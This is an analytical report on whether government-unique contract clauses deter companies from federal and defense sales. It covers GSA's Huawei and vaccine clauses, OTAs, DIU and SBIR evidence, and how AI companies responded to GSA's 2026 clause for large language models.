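GSA began adding the ban to Schedule contracts on August 14, according to GSA's *MAS Quarterly* (2020). Pub K Group's *“Huawei Ban” Means Contract Modifications* reports that 81% of more than 10,000 contract holders had accepted the change by the end of the month. The other 19% were not necessarily refusing, since vendors can be slow to accept even routine changes. When GSA asked the same kind of vendors earlier that year to accept a routine consolidation of its catalogue, about 85% had done so after more than five months, according to FedScoop's *Most contractors have accepted GSA's Mass Mod* (2020). The ban reached nearly the same acceptance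 rate in under three weeks.

Signing did not prove that a company had removed the equipment, although the company could be liable for a false statement. The pressure was also uneven, because the Defense Department apparently obtained a limited temporary waiver, according to Pub K Group's *DNI Apparently Has Granted DoD a Limited Temporary Waiver of Section 889*.

The vaccine mandate for federal contractors was more controversial, and some employers and workers objected to its content as well as its cost. GSA sent Schedule vendors the new clause on October 8, 2021, and gave them until November 14 to sign, according to GSA's *MAS Quarterly* (2021). GSA (2021) warned that vendors that refused could not receive new orders and that it might hide their listings. State attorneys general and individual employees went to court, but most companies signed. Federal News Network reported that 95% of about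 12,000 Schedule vendors accepted the clause, and that acceptance was 91% across the other contracts run by the same part of GSA.

The courts intervened before the mandate was fully tested. On November 30 a federal judge blocked it in Kentucky, Ohio and Tennessee, and vendors that had not signed seemed to reappear on GSA's websites, according to the consultancy Federal Schedules (2021). GSA (2021) later told its staff to leave the clause in existing contracts but not to enforce it. Employees had until January to be vaccinated, so companies signed before they had to dismiss or reassign anyone. Some may have expected the courts to step in.

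GSA's acceptance rates do not measure exits, and there appears to be no public count of companies that gave up federal work over either clause. About 600 Schedule vendors had not signed the vaccine clause, so at most that many meant to refuse it. Some of them may have barely used their contracts.

The high acceptance rates also apply only to companies already in the market, which had federal sales to lose by refusing. The same clause might still deter a newcomer. For existing suppliers, the two cases suggest that loud objections to a clause are a poor predictor of how many will reject it.

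### Technology sales under the same rules

While the number of vendors fell, the Defense Department bought more technology from the remaining ones. GAO found that the department's spending on computer systems design by small businesses rose 83% between 2011 and 2020, much faster than its spending on small businesses overall. These are service firms, and many may work mainly for the government, so the figure is only indirect evidence about commercial software companies.

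Sales by the large software and cloud companies are harder to measure because much of the money passes through resellers. Federal News Network reports that federal spending data showed only $60.8 million in direct sales by Oracle in 2015, although agencies also bought its products through several large resellers. Five resellers sold $1.7 billion of products through GSA's technology Schedule in a single year, about 11% of all spending through that Schedule. Counting sales by the name on the contract would attribute those sales to the resellers.

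Some individual companies have clearly expanded their defense work. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, all among GAO's 2017 interviewees, have since won prominent defense business. Some of that business came through simplified purchasing methods, so these wins do not show that the companies accepted every standard clause.

Sales growth is also a poor guide to how companies respond when they object to how a customer will use their product. Google's withdrawal from the military's Project Maven in 2018 and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 were disputes about use rather than the cost of compliance.

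## Do commercial firms come when the clauses are lifted?

If government-unique clauses deter companies, removing them should bring companies in. Other transaction agreements (OTAs) leave out most of the standard clauses, and the Defense Department committed ten times as much money through them in fiscal 2024 as in fiscal 2016. Some companies have made their first defense sale this way, but the department does not know how much of the money reaches nontraditional contractors. The strongest causal study of new defense suppliers found large effects from a reform that let companies propose their own ideas but left the contract clauses unchanged.

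### Where the OTA money went

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the department committed $1.8 billion to prototypes and production through these agreements in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Most of the growth came by 2021, when the total was nearly $17 billion, including $3.4 billion that the Army committed to a COVID-19 vaccine.

Officials decide whether to use an OTA, so this growth mainly shows that they came to prefer OTAs. All of the additional money could have gone to companies that already held standard contracts, so only data on who received it can show whether new suppliers came.

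Between 2021 and 2024 the department committed $62.9 billion through OTAs, 90% of it for prototypes. The table shows the ten largest recipients, as listed by GAO, grouped by type.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Four consortium managers | $24.5 billion | 39% |
| Four traditional contractors (Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris, Raytheon) | $8.2 billion | 13% |
| Two nontraditional contractors (Microsoft, AstraZeneca) | $3.2 billion | 5% |
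| Everyone else | $27.0 billion | 43% |

A consortium is a group of companies, universities and nonprofits organized around a technology such as missiles or space systems. A management organization runs it, sends the government's requests to the members and passes on most of the money. Federal data often list the manager instead of the member doing the work. In 2022, GSA added fields to identify that member, but GAO found that 395 of 2,431 consortium records from 2023 and 2024 still listed the manager as the vendor.

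Because of these gaps, nontraditional contractors' share of direct awards could be anywhere from 5% to 87%. The low end includes only the $3.2 billion that went to Microsoft and AstraZeneca, and the high end includes everything except the $8.2 billion that went to the four traditional firms.

### The 94% figure

About 94% of the money, or $59 billion, went to agreements that officials had marked as having nontraditional participation "to a significant extent". But an agreement can qualify if a single nontraditional subcontractor supplies an important component, and the agreement's whole value then counts toward the 94%.

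The law also raises the figure. A company like Lockheed Martin usually needs a nontraditional participant to qualify for a prototype OTA unless it shares the project's cost, so a figure of 94% may show only that contractors are following the rule.

Data from the consortium managers are more informative. In the four consortia that GAO examined, 80% to 85% of members were nontraditional contractors. Members do not necessarily win work, but nontraditional contractors led about 50% to 60% of the projects awarded from 2021 through 2023, well above the 5% minimum.

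The share of projects that nontraditional firms lead doesn't measure their share of the money. Suppose nontraditional firms lead six of a consortium's ten projects, worth $1 million each, and traditional firms lead the other four, worth $10 million each. Nontraditional firms would then lead 60% of the projects but receive 13% of the money.

GAO also studied 18 major weapon programs that used prototype OTAs. Traditional contractors led most of them, and nontraditional firms usually worked as subcontractors, supplying things like specialty optics for lasers and high-strength alloys for artillery. The Army chose nontraditional companies as prime contractors in two cases. Commercial companies seem least likely to take the lead in weapon programs, so this sample probably understates their role in software.

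### When the standard clauses come back

Prototype OTAs are temporary, and ten of the 18 programs had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for later development and production. Those ten are a small test of whether companies that signed on under an OTA's lighter terms will accept standard ones.

Two Army programs ran into trouble at this point because their nontraditional suppliers were used to commercial proposals and lacked an accounting system that the government would approve. In one program, the prime contractor helped its suppliers meet the cost rules, which added two to three months. In the other, the prime contractor bought the supplier. The government kept the technology in both cases, but the second supplier was no longer an independent company.

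Officials on two other Army programs told GAO they might stay with an OTA if their nontraditional suppliers could not or would not work under a standard contract. This is some of the best evidence in GAO's report that particular clauses matter, because it concerns identifiable suppliers facing a specific change in terms. But the officials described most transition problems as minor. Five of the 18 programs had kept nontraditional firms on for production or planned to, and seven had not decided. The other six had no such firms or no production phase.

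Officials had their own reasons for returning to standard contracts. They wanted to see contractors' costs, and they wanted only the government to be able to end the contract, whereas some OTAs let either side withdraw. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal under the standard clauses, which would have required the company to explain its prices. Army leaders told other officials that their programs were too expensive for an OTA.

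A contracting official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, said OTAs had attracted and kept companies that would not otherwise have worked with the agency. This is the buyer's testimony, and the official credited the agreements' speed as well as their terms. The agency plans to keep buying satellites through successive prototype OTAs, so those companies may never face the standard clauses.

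### The Defense Innovation Unit's newcomers

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon founded in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military, has counted first-time suppliers directly. It makes its prototype awards through OTAs. The figures below come from DIU's *FY 2023 Annual Report* and from testimony by its then director, Doug Beck, in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (Beck, 2024). The testimony is a draft dated 2024 on its cover, but it describes events of 2025.

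| | Through fiscal 2023 | Through fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype awards | 450 | 531 |
| Different vendors | 389 | 411 |
| First-time defense vendors | 38% | 32% |
| Nontraditional contractors | 87% | over 91% |
| Share of completed prototypes that led to a follow-on contract | 51% | 56% |
| Follow-on transitions during the latest year | 10 | 13 |

A newcomer share of about a third is high. GAO classed only 13% to 15% of small defense contractors as new entrants in each year from 2016 to 2020, although it measured newness differently. More than nine in ten awards or vendors were nontraditional, but most were not new to the department.

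The growth since 2023 has brought in few new vendors. DIU made 81 awards in fiscal 2024, but its list of vendors grew by only 22. If the first-time shares refer to awards, the number going to first-time vendors did not rise: it was 171 before (38% of 450) and 170 after (32% of 531). Beck also gives a figure of 170, for "new solutions" from first-time vendors. Either almost none of the 2024 awards went to companies new to defense, or the 32% comes from dividing an old count by the new total.

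DIU received 2,436 proposals in fiscal 2024, about 30 for each award it made, so a lack of interest from companies did not limit the number of awards. Many companies will bid when the terms are light and the process is short, though some of these bidders presumably already sold to the government.

The 56% follow-on rate covers only completed prototypes, as GAO noted in a separate review of DIU. By the end of fiscal 2023, 62 of DIU's 450 prototype awards (14%) had led to a follow-on contract, though some prototypes were still under way. The annual number of follow-on contracts also fell, from 17 in 2022 to 10 in 2023, according to Defense Daily.

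The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) counts several kinds of follow-on, including production OTAs, conventional ordering contracts and GSA Schedule listings. Some companies that entered through an OTA have therefore later accepted more standard terms. This suggests the clauses were a barrier they could overcome once they had a customer, but DIU does not report how many companies did so.

### Winners and losers at the award line

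These figures all describe companies that came, and none shows what the same companies would have done without the special treatment. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an answer by studying an Air Force program that ran two kinds of competition side by side.

The program is part of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which funds research at companies with fewer than 500 employees. In a "Conventional" competition, the Air Force asks for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran "Open" competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The first award in an Open competition paid about $50,000 for three months' work, which produced a report on whether the idea was feasible. A Conventional award paid $150,000 for nine months.

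Simply comparing winners with losers would be misleading, because the winners may have been better companies to begin with. Howell and colleagues instead compared companies just above and just below the funding cutoff. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores, ranked the proposals and funded as many as the budget allowed. Companies on either side of the cutoff were therefore nearly alike, and the size of the budget decided which of them won. A jump in later success at the cutoff is good evidence that the award caused it.

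In simplified form, their model is

Y = b₁ × Award + b₂ × (Award × Open) + rank + competition

where Y is a later outcome, such as winning a defense contract. Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 for Open competitions. The last two terms adjust for a company's distance from the line and for differences between competitions. The effect of winning a Conventional award is b₁, and the effect of winning an Open award is b₁ + b₂.

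Winning an Open award raised a company's chance of a later defense contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, the sum of b₁ (−8.6) and b₂ (20.0). The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

| Outcome by January 2023 | Average for all applicants | Effect of a Conventional award | Effect of an Open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR, above $50,000 | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
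| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 points | +11.8 points |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 points | +8.9 points |
| More than one later SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 points | −0.7 points |

Conventional awards had no statistically detectable effect on contracts or venture capital. Their one positive effect was to help companies win more SBIR awards, and that estimate is only weakly significant. Open awards were a third the size of Conventional ones, but they helped companies sell to the rest of the department and raise private money. About half of the later contracts came from services other than the Air Force.

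The size of the 20-point gap between the two kinds of award is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 39 points. The gap shrinks to 9.4 points when all proposals since 2003 are included, but it remains statistically significant. It had the same direction in most of the other checks, including one restricted to the two companies on either side of each line. Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Defense Department, but the study passed peer review and appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 2025.

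### Who applied

Open competitions drew somewhat different applicants from Conventional ones. Among Open applicants, 20% were in the San Francisco, Boston or New York areas, compared with 12% of Conventional applicants, and 10% had already raised venture capital, compared with 2%. Open applicants were also less likely to have held a defense contract (11% compared with 16%).

In both groups, at least 84% of applicants had no earlier defense contract. The sample overstates the share of newcomers because it leaves out previous SBIR winners, but the ordinary program was evidently not closed to companies without defense experience.

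The benefits also did not depend on attracting young startups. The advantage of Open awards in winning later contracts was clear among companies with more than five employees and among those older than about four years. Among smaller or younger companies, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Howell and colleagues also looked at 507 companies that had already been willing to deal with the Air Force, having applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one. Winning an Open award, for a product of their own choosing, raised their chance of a later defense contract by 16.4 percentage points.

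### The clauses stayed the same

The reform changed who defined the problem but kept the contract clauses, so the study cannot show how many companies the clauses deter. Like most of the surveys, it also leaves out companies that read the terms and never applied.

The result still matters for the argument about clauses because companies won more defense business after a change that had nothing to do with audits, accounting or data rights. Many small technology companies may therefore be missing from the defense market because the government never asks for what they make, a problem that shorter contracts would not fix. Howell and colleagues think the Open awards worked by revealing useful products the department had not known about, and by giving companies evidence of a large potential customer to show investors.

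Anduril, which makes software and hardware for the military, won its first federal contract, an Open award, in 2019. By 2023 it had won at least $756 million from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command. But Anduril set out to sell to the military from the start, so its success is weak evidence about commercial companies that are wary of doing so.

Open competitions also offered much better odds, with about two proposals for each winner against nearly six in Conventional ones. In the entry model, firms are more willing to bear the same compliance cost when their odds are better. This could explain part of the difference in who applied, but not why winners did so much better afterwards than companies that narrowly lost.

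### Repeat winners

Small businesses are exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, one of the most criticized requirements, so companies in the SBIR program never faced them. Amanda Bresler, whose firm PW Communications has studied the program for the Navy and the Air Force, found that established companies still took most of the money. This suggests that the standards were not the main obstacle for newcomers.

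*Exploring SBA Programs* (Bresler, 2024), testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that existing government contractors received more than 90% of the Defense Department's money for first-phase awards from fiscal 2010 to 2019. Between 2012 and 2021, the 5% of companies with the most awards (about 235) received 49% of all first- and second-phase funding. The top 25 received $2.3 billion, or 18%.

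The 90% figure may count companies that entered early in the decade as existing contractors. Howell and colleagues used a stricter test and found that 20% to 25% of the department's first-phase money in the 2010s went to companies with no SBIR award in the previous three years. By both measures, the program mostly funded companies that had already worked with the department. At the Energy Department, whose competitions are broader, the share going to companies without a recent award was about 50% in 2019.

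Bresler blames the application process more than the contract terms. Instructions can exceed 50 pages and contradict each other. Some companies hire advisers, who typically charge a retainer of $3,000 to $7,500 plus 5% of the contract's value if it is under $2 million. If the retainer covered one proposal, a company that won a $50,000 award would spend 11% to 20% of it on the adviser.

Of the 4,703 companies Bresler followed that won the award, only 16% went on to win a "Phase III" contract, the clearest sign that the government was buying what it had paid to develop. Counting every later defense contract and subcontract raises the share to 63%, but many of those may have been for unrelated work. Bresler said that companies with good commercial sales often gave up on the public sector because pursuing further contracts cost too much.

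Clauses do play a part in her account. Small companies leave partly because nobody will tell them which accounting or cybersecurity systems they would need, or what those would cost. Her own firm's second-phase award came nearly a year late because a contracting officer mistakenly recorded a fixed-price contract as a cost-reimbursement contract, which set off an unwarranted audit. Some of her engineers left during the delay. A new officer fixed the problem within days.

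Bresler's firm sells data and advice on these problems, so she has an interest in describing the system as hard to navigate. Her figures on who received the money come from public records and do not depend on her explanation of them.

### Speed, money and recruiters

OTAs remove clauses, but the programs that use them change several other things that a supplier would welcome.

OTAs are often faster than standard contracts. One official told GAO that companies have one to two months to submit a proposal for an OTA, compared with three to six for a standard contract. Reviewing oral presentations saved one program about three months. But the OTAs in GAO's sample took between one and 16 months to award, and the department's guide warns that negotiating every term can take longer than accepting standard ones. Still, suppliers in the surveys complained most about slow buying, so any gain in speed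 could attract companies that never minded the clauses.

They also come with money. Congress gave DIU its own funds to help the military services begin buying what DIU had tested, and DIU put $15 million into small Army drones in 2024. Another fund, which helps small and nontraditional companies move from development into production, has grown from $100 million in 2022 to $400 million, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. One DIU supplier, Teleidoscope, received $16.77 million from it for cameras that help protect Washington's airspace, years earlier than it otherwise would have.

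DIU also recruits companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon, through five offices and five regional hubs. Beck describes pilot programs that lend companies a security officer, check their cybersecurity and help them through software approvals. This help makes federal requirements easier to meet without removing them. If the programs work, some companies were put off by rules they could have met with a little assistance.

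Nobody has separated these influences from the effect of the missing clauses. A company might have signed with DIU because of the lighter terms, the quick decision, the money or the person who called to explain the process.

The breadth of the "nontraditional" label makes the problem worse. Even Microsoft counts as nontraditional, although it once had an Army production OTA for augmented-reality headsets worth up to $21.9 billion. In *Analysis of Nontraditional Contractors as a Proxy for Innovation*, Almonte (2019) tried to predict the label from a company's growth, defense revenue, distance from a technology hub and consortium membership. Her model was right for 79.6% of vendors. Guessing "nontraditional" every time would have been right at least as often in the four consortia GAO examined, though her sample may have had a different mix of vendors.

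The exemptions from cost and accounting rules that Congress passed in December 2025 could provide a cleaner test, because they apply to ordinary contracts and do not by themselves bring faster awards, new money or recruiters. GAO's OTA data end in September 2024, too early to show any effect. Congress has told the department to track the number and value of OTA awards to nontraditional contractors and small businesses, but a researcher would also need to know which companies were new to the department, and to have the same information for ordinary contracts. Other changes would still make the result harder to interpret, including a March 2025 order that made OTAs the default for the department's main software-buying process.

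## How did AI companies respond to the GSA's contract clause for AI?

Companies and their trade associations objected to both drafts of the GSA AI clause, mainly because it would create work and hold them responsible for models they do not control. GSA addressed many of these objections in the final text. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to new government-wide discounts while GSA was finishing the clause and putting it into effect. Those deals are weak evidence of how developers view the final text, because by the end of October 2026 GSA had not yet asked its Schedule vendors to accept it.

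### The March draft

On March 6, 2026, GSA sent industry *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a nine-page draft clause for every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract, and would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A developer would therefore probably have had to lift its usage rules and filters for government users, but could have left in place any refusals the model had learned.

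The license resembled the "any lawful use" term at the center of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, as FedScoop pointed out in *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*.

The clause allowed vendors to use only American AI systems, with no components that foreign companies had made or controlled. Vendors had to make "commercial efforts" to keep those systems truthful and nonpartisan. They were also responsible for every company whose AI they used, even one that had no contract with the government. The clause overrode a vendor's policies and commercial agreements wherever they conflicted with it.

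A paragraph at the end of the draft softened some of this by letting an agency and a vendor agree to revise parts of the clause for a particular order. They could revise the part with the license and the rule on refusals, which covered how the model could be used. They could not revise the parts on human oversight, neutrality and incident reports, including when a vendor had to report a security incident.

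The draft took vendors by surprise. Jennifer Aubel, a consultant who had worked on GSA contracts for nearly 20 years, told FedScoop that she had never seen GSA introduce such a large change in this way. Kelsey Hayes, a government contracts lawyer, called the attempt to override commercial terms "jaw-dropping". GSA originally allowed two weeks for comments but extended the deadline to April 3 after companies asked for more time.

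A company that refused the AI clause could lose Schedule sales that had nothing to do with AI. GSA planned to add the clause through a mass modification, which sends every Schedule vendor the same amendment. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned that contracting officers rarely grant exceptions, and that GSA can decline to extend a vendor's contract if the vendor has not accepted the amendment. GSA had used similar pressure with the vaccine clause in 2021.

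### From draft to final text

On June 17, GSA published a revised draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by August 3. The revised clause covered only large language models (LLMs). GSA issued the final text on September 28 as a class deviation, a departure from its acquisition rules that it can apply before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA says a rulemaking with another round of comments will follow.

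Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June draft as more narrowly tailored than the March draft. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes further cuts in September.

| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | September 28 final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except incidental use and LLMs inside common commercial products | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and receives or produces government data; internal and incidental use exempt |
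| Uses and refusals | License for any lawful purpose; no refusals based on vendor policy | Narrower license; clause overrides conflicting vendor policies | Clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies |
| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for LLMs from U.S.-incorporated companies | Preference for U.S. systems safe from foreign government control; partial exception for some open models |
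| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and nonpartisan | Duty to ensure truthfulness and neutrality; ban on introducing partisan bias | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Flowdown | Vendor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate clauses for four supply-chain roles | Covers subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected incident | Within 72 hours, including incidents at third parties that handle government data | Within 72 hours, for incidents that affect the LLM and may affect government data |

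In June, GSA narrowed the broad license, which was the term most likely to trouble a developer that restricts how customers use its models. It is less clear whether GSA kept the ban on refusals. Neither *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) nor MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* mentions such a ban in the final clause, though news reports can easily leave out a detail like this. If GSA dropped the ban, a developer's usage policy would presumably still apply to government customers unless it conflicted with another part of the clause.

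The August comments are a poor guide to what developers thought of the license, because GSA had already narrowed it. By then, the draft was mostly rules on data, supply chains and reporting.

### Objections to the burden

GSA received 79 comments by the August deadline, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule* (2026). The most common objection in the reported comments was that the clause put duties on the wrong company.

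The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell through GSA, explained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors build on or use somebody else's model, so they cannot guarantee that the model is neutral, stop its developer's staff from reviewing content, or make the developer disclose the steps behind an answer. The June draft also required a contractor to certify within 30 days of an award whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. The coalition said developers do not typically share this information with customers.

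Palantir, whose software lets customers run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's system does. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Microsoft was also worried about its role in providing third-party and open models.

Nvidia argued that the June draft would shut open models, which anyone can download and run, out of government contracts. The draft would have passed duties on to the developers of these models, who may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Nvidia said these developers could not meet the requirements.

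These complaints do not fit neatly under either burden or content. Extra money would not help a contractor whose model developer refuses to disclose something, unless the contractor could use it to persuade the developer. In the entry model from the first section, the problem adds to expected liability (L), because the contractor would be making a promise that only the developer could keep.

Other complaints were more conventional. The coalition feared that cautious contracting officers would insert the clause wherever an employee might use a chatbot to draft a report. It asked GSA to exempt internal tools and to count only data submitted directly to the model. In comments summarized in PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, asked for a phased timeline and a lighter compliance burden.

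The associations disagreed about whether to keep the neutrality rule. The Information Technology Industry Council wanted GSA to delete it because the government had not explained how it would judge compliance and contractors would face an "impossible performance standard". The Professional Services Council was willing to keep it if GSA published its benchmarks and evaluation criteria. Both objected to the uncertainty over how to comply, which is an objection to the rule's burden, even though the rule concerns what a model may say.

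### Objections to the content

The clearest objection to the clause's content in the comments was about ownership. The June draft gave the government full ownership of everything the model generated under the contract, even if an output drew on material the contractor already owned. Suppose a company connects an LLM to its own repair manuals, and the model answers an agency's question largely by copying from one of them. The coalition warned that the government might then own that passage without having negotiated or paid for it.

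Suppliers had expressed similar fears to the House panel in 2011 and to GAO in 2017. An AI vendor may have more to lose, because its prompts, retrieval methods and reference material can leave traces in the model's output.

Palantir's objections went furthest: it wanted GSA to withdraw the clause, while most of the associations wanted it revised. Palantir argued that GSA had no authority to issue the rule, and that the clause violated the Streamlining Act of 1994 by requiring more than standard commercial practice. It also said the clause conflicted with legal limits on what defense agencies may require from contractors, including a ban on demanding proprietary intellectual property as a condition of an award.

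### Palantir's warning

Palantir told GSA that the clause would probably prevent it from selling AI products through GSA contracts. It expected its government customers to buy its most valuable AI products through other contracts instead. Its head of government contracting, Menaka Kalaskar, had given a similar warning at a July 14 listening session, according to FedScoop (2026). Will reports that companies more generally were warning they might have to pursue government work outside GSA.

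Palantir could leave GSA's contracts and keep many of its federal customers, because it already sells a great deal through the Pentagon's own purchasing methods. Oracle had similar options when it withdrew from the Schedule in 2016. The warning is therefore more credible than a threat to abandon government work altogether, but it is weaker evidence of how much Palantir would give up to avoid the clause.

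At the listening session, Kalaskar had also suggested that the government could put such a clause in the FAR overhaul if it needed one. A FAR clause would close off many of the other routes. Her suggestion implies that part of Palantir's complaint was about GSA acting alone.

### What frontier developers said

The published accounts contain very little from the companies that train the leading models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed a July letter with more than 230 companies, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, urging the government to protect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia cited the letter in its comment, but the letter doesn't show what OpenAI, Google and Meta thought of GSA's terms on oversight or incident reports.

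Neither Washington Technology nor Will mentions a separate comment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Some of them may still have sent one, since Washington Technology based its article on about a dozen of the 79 comments. The companies could also have left the argument to trade associations or raised their concerns with GSA privately.

The debate therefore mostly reflects the views of companies that resell, adapt or host models. Their main complaint would not apply in the same way to a frontier developer selling its own model, because the developer decides how the model is trained, what it records and who sees the customer's data.

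### Which complaints changed the text

Several changes in the final clause closely match commenters' requests. GSA exempted contractors' internal tools and limited the clause to data submitted directly to the LLM or produced by it, as the coalition had requested. The coalition also thought the phrase "created for" the government could cover contractors' own material, and GSA dropped it from the definition of data the government would own.

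GSA confirmed that contractors keep ownership of their existing products and materials, even when they improve them during the contract, and extended this protection to material they develop independently after the contract begins. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 13 alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the final definition of the model's outputs excludes a contractor's underlying background data. GSA therefore largely answered the main objection to the clause's content.

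Nvidia had written that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final flowdown rule does much the same, covering only subcontractors that handle government data. GSA also exempted developers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as their weights, from receiving the foreign-control terms. Developers who publish only weights did not get that exemption, even though their models were the subject of the July letter. They may still avoid the flowdown if they never handle government data, but a contractor using such a model would have to meet the foreign-control terms itself.

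GSA replaced most of the neutrality language with a requirement that vendors make reasonable efforts to provide accurate and objective answers. It kept the right to run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Vendors therefore have a lighter duty, but still don't know exactly how the government will judge their models.

GSA did not make every change the commenters requested. The clause still overrides a vendor's commercial agreements, which will probably remain a concern, according to Mondaq. Contractors also remain responsible when they do not control the underlying model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The coalition had asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer would not cooperate.

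One change made the clause harsher by letting the government suspend use of an LLM at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension until the vendor fixed the LLM's performance problems. But GSA also limited what a vendor can owe for removing its system after a termination for cause to 25% of the value of the affected order.

The written comments may not have caused the changes that match them. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that GSA's memo gives a July approval date for the LLM section, before the comment period ended. Some changes may have come from the July listening session, where the law professor Jessica Tillipman proposed a test for information that reveals how the government works. Will notes that the final clause contains a similar definition.

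GSA also rewrote the clause before any Schedule vendor had to accept or refuse it, so nobody can now find out whether Palantir would have moved its AI sales elsewhere under the June terms, or how many vendors would have refused the March draft.

### The discount deals

While GSA was revising the clause, it was renewing its OneGov agreements, which set government-wide prices for technology companies' products. GSA had added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic products to the Schedule in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. In their first offers, OpenAI charged $1 per agency (GSA, 2025) and Anthropic advertised a price of $1. xAI later charged $0.42 per agency, according to GSA.

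| Developer | Earlier offer | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, through September 30 | 50% off usage for 27 months from October 1 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user, extended to October 31 | 40% off usage, announced October 27; no published end date |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, originally through September 30 | Same offer, extended to November 15 |

OpenAI's new deal replaces an almost free product with one that agencies pay for as they use it. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (2026) reports that the deal requires no minimum spending. OpenAI is also waiving its usual license fee of $15 per user per month. The deal runs until December 31, 2028, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

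Anthropic announced its larger deal eight days after the clause took effect, while its dispute with the Pentagon continued. The deal covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API. Anthropic said weekly active users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Google had not announced a similar deal by then, and its extended offer was due to end on November 15, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

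The new prices are weak evidence of what compliance costs. Both developers will now earn more from heavy users than they did from $1 offers, but FedScoop notes that private-sector contracts have also been moving quickly to usage-based pricing, so the increase may not be a charge for complying with the clause. The new prices are also still discounts, with no visible surcharge for the government's terms.

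The developers' motives are clearer from their earlier offers. A company that charges an agency $1 makes no profit on that sale, so it presumably expects a later benefit, such as future sales or a better reputation. A developer willing to give its product away for a year to win government users is unlikely to stop selling to the government over a modest reporting burden.

### Whether the deals carry the clause

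GSA says OpenAI's agreement incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions", but the announcement doesn't give a clause number. The phrase may refer to a version of the clause, since GSA titled its March draft "Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions". The two sides announced their agreement before GSA published the final text, and it is unclear which version, if any, OpenAI accepted.

The link is even weaker for Anthropic. Reports of its deal in FedScoop, MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) describe the prices and products but do not mention the clause. The timing doesn't show whether the clause covers the deal, because the clause applies automatically only to GSA solicitations issued from October 19 and the resulting contracts. Contracting officers can choose to add it to older contracts.

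The clause should reach both developers' products through the Schedule, where agencies can order them. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule on November 6 in a package of changes called Refresh 34, so at the end of October no vendor had yet had the chance to decline the contract modification. A developer that sells through a reseller may never sign the modification itself, but if the developer handles government data, the reseller would have to pass the relevant terms on to it.

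Both developers knew a clause was coming when they agreed to their deals. GSA had published the June draft months before the OpenAI deal, and the final text was already in force when Anthropic announced its own. They evidently did not expect the terms to make government sales unattractive. But agencies can also buy their models through cloud providers, so a developer could expand its federal business while hoping to avoid the clause on some orders.

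### The terms closest to safety conditions

Parts of the clause resemble AI safety conditions that a government might set. The vendor must give the government "commercially reasonable means" to oversee the system, intervene in its work and trace what it did. When an LLM works through several steps, such as searching for documents or using other software, the vendor must make available a summary of the recorded steps. The vendor must also report any material violation of the clause or relevant security incident within 72 hours of learning of it.

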